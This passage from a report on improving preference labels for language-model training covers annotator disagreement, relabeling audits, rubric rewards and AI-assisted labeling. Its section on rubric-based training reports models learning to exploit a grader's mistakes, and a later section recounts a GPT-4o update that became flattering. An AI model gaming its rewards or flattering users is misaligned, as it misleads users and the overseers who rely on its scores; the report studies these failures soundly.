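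| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on comparisons with a range of annotator agreement was also the best at predicting annotators' choices on new comparisons. Annotators agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse, so if a model is trained only on those pairs, its training data includes few finer differences. But disputed comparisons were much less useful on their own, and the model trained on a range of agreement matched the experts' judgments of factual consistency much less closely than the one trained on high agreement.

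Disputed labels made no meaningful difference to the simulated figures that Metcalf and colleagues trained, perhaps because people have fewer conflicting values about walking.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement about offensive language. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany used five-point scales to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' responses became.

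Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 percentage points, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 23. Taking a majority vote reduced it by 16 points, using a single rating per response by 15, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 4.

Part of this may come from the amount of training data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as keeping a single rating per response. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Only about 15% of responses had unanimous ratings, and averaging retains some of the minority's influence when raters disagree. If two people rate a response 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

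Forced choices can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on local topics. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority's approval. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the others that a majority approved.

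The paper uses the question of when Malaysia became independent to illustrate the problem. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers make sense, but the choice may matter more to someone from Sabah.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The figure therefore mostly reflects the high approval rate. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were applying different cultural perspectives, and Chua and colleagues give examples of rejected winners and discarded alternatives that fit this explanation.

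Discarding an acceptable response also hurts no one if the same people accept the winning response. It hurts people who reject the winning response but would have accepted another, and the 79% doesn't measure how many of them there were.

### Whose values end up in the pool

When annotators disagree because of their values, the result depends on who was available to label. Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants' odds of rating a response as more emotionally aware were 44% higher than white participants', so if half of white participants gave the higher rating, about 59% of Black participants would.

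These differences carried over into the trained models. Ali and colleagues trained the same models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar.

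This doesn't mean that one group's labels are better. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did the scoring, and its scores may reflect some groups' views of emotional awareness more closely than others'. Its scores matched two human experts' 85% of the time, but on only 50 responses. Opinions also varied widely within groups, where agreement on toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa. A vendor that hires a certain number of conservatives or women will get some of the range of opinion, but can't assume that each person speaks for the group.

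Vendors usually recruit for skills, language, price and speed, and any of these can change the mix of values among annotators. A job that pays by the task and offers evening work will attract different people from one with fixed hours. People who complete more tasks also have more influence, as the Mechanical Turk workers did on Anthropic's project. Screening can narrow the pool further. An entry test that rewards agreement with the researchers about which statements are offensive selects partly for the researchers' values.

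Even researchers who try to balance a participant pool may fail. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced range of ages and political views, but 73% of their participants were 40 or younger, only 4% were over 60, and 19% were conservative or fairly conservative.

Suppose 70% of people aged 40 or younger prefer response A, compared with 40% of older people. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, 55% choose A. In a pool with that study's age mix, 62% do, and A's lead in the reward model's scores rises from 0.20 to 0.49 points.

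PRISM recruited its participants more deliberately. It also used paid participants from Prolific, but they came from 75 countries. Its British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants described their background and how they wanted an AI system to behave before they rated anything. An anonymous code links each rating to this profile, so researchers can check whether disagreement is related to age or nationality. They can't do that with ordinary preference labels if the vendor delivers only the winning response.

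PRISM still leaves out many people. Everyone in it spoke English and had signed up for paid online research, and 1,500 people can't represent 75 countries in any detail. But a large vendor can reach many kinds of people, so if the developer asks for a particular mix and pays for it, the vendor's pool can be far more representative than a handful of researchers who work in the same office.

A developer may also have good reasons to want one standard. Someone who tells a chatbot that she is thinking of suicide should get a careful response, regardless of which annotators labeled the data. A company may have to follow a law that most annotators dislike. In these cases, annotators extend the designers' views, in Coyne's sense, so even a sincere departure from the standard is an error. Disagreement is still useful because it shows the team where its guidelines are unclear or unpopular.

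A developer that does want the public's view has to decide both whom to recruit and how to combine their labels. Even a perfectly representative pool would contain only a minority of low-income students, so the college chatbot could still learn to leave out the grants. It also matters which responses annotators see. Ali and colleagues cite research on the Community Alignment dataset, in which 21 leading language models had much less varied preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. If both responses express the same outlook, an annotator who sees things differently can only pick the one she dislikes less.

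## Which remedies recover the lost signal, and at what cost?

Before paying to recover a lost signal, a commissioning team should find out how much it is losing. The cheapest way is a relabeling audit, in which a researcher relabels a random sample of the vendor's items without seeing the vendor's labels.

Suppose the researcher and the vendor match on 300 of 400 items, or 75%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

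1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points either way. If the 400 items cover four subjects equally, the margin for each subject is about 8 points, so a team that suspects trouble in one subject should sample more of it.

The 75% means little until the team knows how often its own researchers agree with each other. A second researcher should judge the same items without seeing the first researcher's answers. If the two researchers also match 75% of the time, the audit has found no loss. Suppose instead they match 80% of the time. If every item has a right answer and everyone makes independent mistakes, each researcher is right about 89% of the time and the vendor's labels are right about 82% of the time. With only 400 items, a gap that small could still be chance.

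The team should also read the 100 mismatches. If the researcher chose the longer answer on half of all the items and the vendor's annotators only made random errors, the annotators would have chosen the longer answer in about 50 of the mismatches, and rarely in fewer than 40 or more than 60. If they chose it in 70, they value length more than the researcher does.

An audit takes little time. Annotators on *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project to build better reward models, spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair of responses. At that pace, auditing 400 pairs would take each researcher at most about 33 hours.

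An audit only measures how far the labels differ from the judgement of whoever relabels them. Researchers who can't judge drug interactions, for example, should have independent pharmacists do the relabeling. If researchers want to know what the public thinks, a label that differs from their own opinion isn't necessarily an error.

### A small group that can ask questions

Annotators who work directly with researchers can find out what a guideline is for, how the project lead settled earlier cases, and what the model has started doing wrong. The best evidence for this arrangement is still Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, but it changed so many things at once that its results don't show which changes helped.

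*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes an experiment on one of those things, the information and tools that annotators have. The project used fewer than 20 trained annotators, and some of the researchers labeled alongside them. The same annotators judged three similar sets of response pairs under different conditions. The researchers measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average score on standard tests.

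| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before the new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. The 3.2-point gain is harder to dismiss, and it came from the same people. A vendor could give its annotators the same notes and tools, but it would have to allow them time to look things up and let them openly use AI assistants, which many vendors forbid.

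The main drawback of a small group is low volume. Skywork's team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total. At that rate, a million labels would take nearly eight years. The researchers put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, or $10,000 to $70,000 for 100,000 labels. That excludes the researchers' own labeling, which they did without extra pay.

A small group of annotators also won't have expertise in every subject. Skywork's researchers found that their annotators couldn't judge some of the mathematics, code and specialist questions, so the researchers relied on AI tools for these instead of paying experts.

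### Expert checklists that a model grades

Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on questions that no program can check automatically, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in medicine and science. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model graded them. In one version, the grader decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the answer's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

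One of their rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, have a weight of 1 each. Three important criteria have 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and a warning about overcorrection has 0.9, for a total of 5.3.

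Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data, and then tells the doctor to give all 780 within four hours. It earns 1.7 points, or 32% of the maximum, for advice that could harm the patient. Another criterion, worth 0.7 points, requires both the steps of the calculation and the reduced dose. A grader that checks only the steps would raise the reward to 45%.

In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, the test built on physicians' rubrics, this model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks given without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also compared several sources of training signal on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

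| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| No rubric, but a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good answer, so experts might contribute as much by answering questions as by writing rubrics. They may also contribute little on this test, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2% in another comparison.

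HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and testing. A high score therefore shows that the trained model satisfies rubrics, but its answers may not be better. The method also improved results by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where that objection doesn't apply.

### When the model learns the checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, Scale AI, examined that weakness. The researchers trained models with rubrics and had three stronger models from different companies check the grading. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the trained model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Among criteria for which an answer had newly earned credit, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early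 in training to 65% by the end.

A stronger grader kept this share between 15% and 21% but costs substantially more to run. Both graders' most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three checkers compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

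The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The rubric for the ibuprofen question likewise gives 10 out of 10 to an answer that warns of the interaction, mentions the kidneys and recommends seeing a doctor, even if the answer also includes a dangerous dose. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics did somewhat better, putting 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted material.

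The checkers in this study were models, which may share preferences that people don't have. Most of the training rubrics came from an automated process rather than experts, and the researchers ran each setup only once. But Scale AI sells expert data, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at random in each training step, so that the checklist varies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets all of them. If the formula and the safe dose formed one group, the dangerous bicarbonate answer would earn nothing for the formula. Neither method can supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins.

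Some criteria may be hard to write down. *JudgmentBench* (2026) argues that experienced evaluators recognize qualities they find difficult to list, and *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often grade essays partly by criteria that students never see. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) looked for such criteria and found that automatically built rubrics left some of people's preferences unexplained. The paper cautions that it reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and that no expert wrote any of the rubrics. An expert might have been able to put the missing criteria into words.

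A commissioning team could check whether a rubric captures an expert's judgment by having her write it and then choose between pairs of answers without using it. Where her choice contradicts the rubric's scores, she can try to explain why. The team can add a criterion for each reason she can explain, and still use her direct comparisons for the qualities she can't.

### AI labels under human guidance

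Developers have used models as annotators since at least 2022, when Anthropic's researchers published Constitutional AI. They wrote a fixed set of principles and had a model judge which of two answers followed them better. These judgements replaced people's labels about harmfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric-based training to the same work. In both methods, people decide on the standard and a model applies it.

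In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people also guide the model with examples. Annotators label a small set of pairs, and language models label many more after seeing up to eight similar human-labeled pairs. The researchers train a reward model on the language models' labels and test it on the human ones. They then collect more pairs like those it got wrong and repeat. After eight rounds, they use the reward models, with some help from language models, to filter and correct tens of millions of public comparisons without further human labeling.

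The human labels were hard to replace. In the first round, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people did. The researchers credit another 0.9 points to showing the language models similar pairs that people had labeled. After eight rounds, the full process reached 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version without human labels.

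The researchers also compared how often different annotators reproduced the project's human labels:

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favors combining people and models, because the people who made the original labels had worked that way themselves, using AI assistants and search engines. The similar examples in the last row also came from the same collection of labels used to score the method. The percentages therefore show how well each method reproduces Skywork's procedure, not how often it is right. Even with this advantage, adding models without the similar examples improved on people alone by only one point for subjective questions.

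Skywork also ran a check closer to a relabeling audit, in which people judged random samples of the public comparisons that its reward models had filtered. They agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and with 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The paper doesn't report the sample sizes or whether the judges could see the existing labels. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a modest number of careful human labels can clean up a much larger collection.

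The researchers also estimate that a guided AI label is often 10 to 100 times cheaper than a human one. At the prices in their budgeting example, $50,000 could buy either 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each. These prices don't cover expert work. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour and spends five minutes on a pair costs about $33 per label.

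The savings come with a loss of variety. Skywork's annotators prioritized questions with objective answers and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. They also followed instructions about what each response should do rather than their own preferences, which the researchers acknowledge may leave out minority views. If the language models share a bias that the human examples don't expose, they can repeat it in millions of labels. The team can test these models, which it can't do with chatbots that annotators use secretly.

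### Feedback from the person who asked

Users know what they wanted, which no annotator can look up. The woman who was learning English would know at once that she wanted her verbs corrected. Many users also know more about the subject of their question than an annotator would. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses and asks which is better, so it can collect these judgements without paying for them.

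But users have little reason to judge carefully, and a developer can't easily test them because it doesn't choose their questions, so it can't insert gold questions or ask for the same judgement twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes generating the two responses with models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a fully attentive user will choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, someone who clicks at random will choose it in about 25, and a user who is attentive only some of the time will fall in between. The developer can estimate each user's attention from these counts and discard the labels of those who seem careless.

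Researchers tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation of 400 users who made 50 comparisons each. They trained one model on all the labels and another on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the setup. It made no difference when both responses in a comparison came from the same model, because attentive users then choose each side about half the time, as careless users do.

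A reward model made the simulated users' choices when they were paying attention, and their other choices were random. The experiment therefore tests only whether the method can remove random errors, which would average out anyway as labels accumulated. Real users may also share habits, such as favoring answers that agree with them. A careful user with unusual tastes can also look careless. For example, someone who likes the weaker model's short answers may choose it half the time, as she would if she were clicking at random. The researchers suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when preferences differ in this way.

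OpenAI ran into the problem of shared habits in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, readers can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

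The same account shows why a developer shouldn't rely on users alone. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other evaluations and a trial with users looked good. The trial measured whether people liked the model, which was a poor way to detect flattery.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

The mismatches found in an audit can help a team decide which remedy to pay for. If a researcher reads them and finds that annotators misunderstood the guidelines, better instructions may be enough. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the annotators lacked.

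| What the labels lack | Remedy that fits best | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the team's aims and past rulings | A small group in contact with researchers | A few thousand labels a week, and researchers' time |
| Expert knowledge | Experts' answers or rubrics, with a strong grader | Experts' fees, and answers that satisfy the checklist but get worse |
| Volume, on questions with clear answers | AI labels guided by human examples | Often 1–10% of the price of human labels, but any bias in the models spreads |
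| Knowledge of what the user wanted | Users' own choices, with a separate check on accuracy | Little or no pay, but a pull toward flattery |

Teams can combine these remedies. A small group could label the examples that guide the models, and experts could supply reference answers for questions the group can't judge. Users' choices could then show where the trained model's answers still differ from what people want. Each remedy introduces its own errors, so the team should repeat the audit on the trained model's answers, with people who haven't seen the rubric.

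None of these remedies does much to widen the range of values that labels reflect when it is too narrow. A small group is likely to narrow the range further, one expert's rubric applies her priorities to every answer, and Skywork's method favors uncontroversial questions. Users are more varied, but they represent only the people who use the product and bother to respond. A team that wants a wider range of views may do better with a large vendor that can recruit a specified mix of people.
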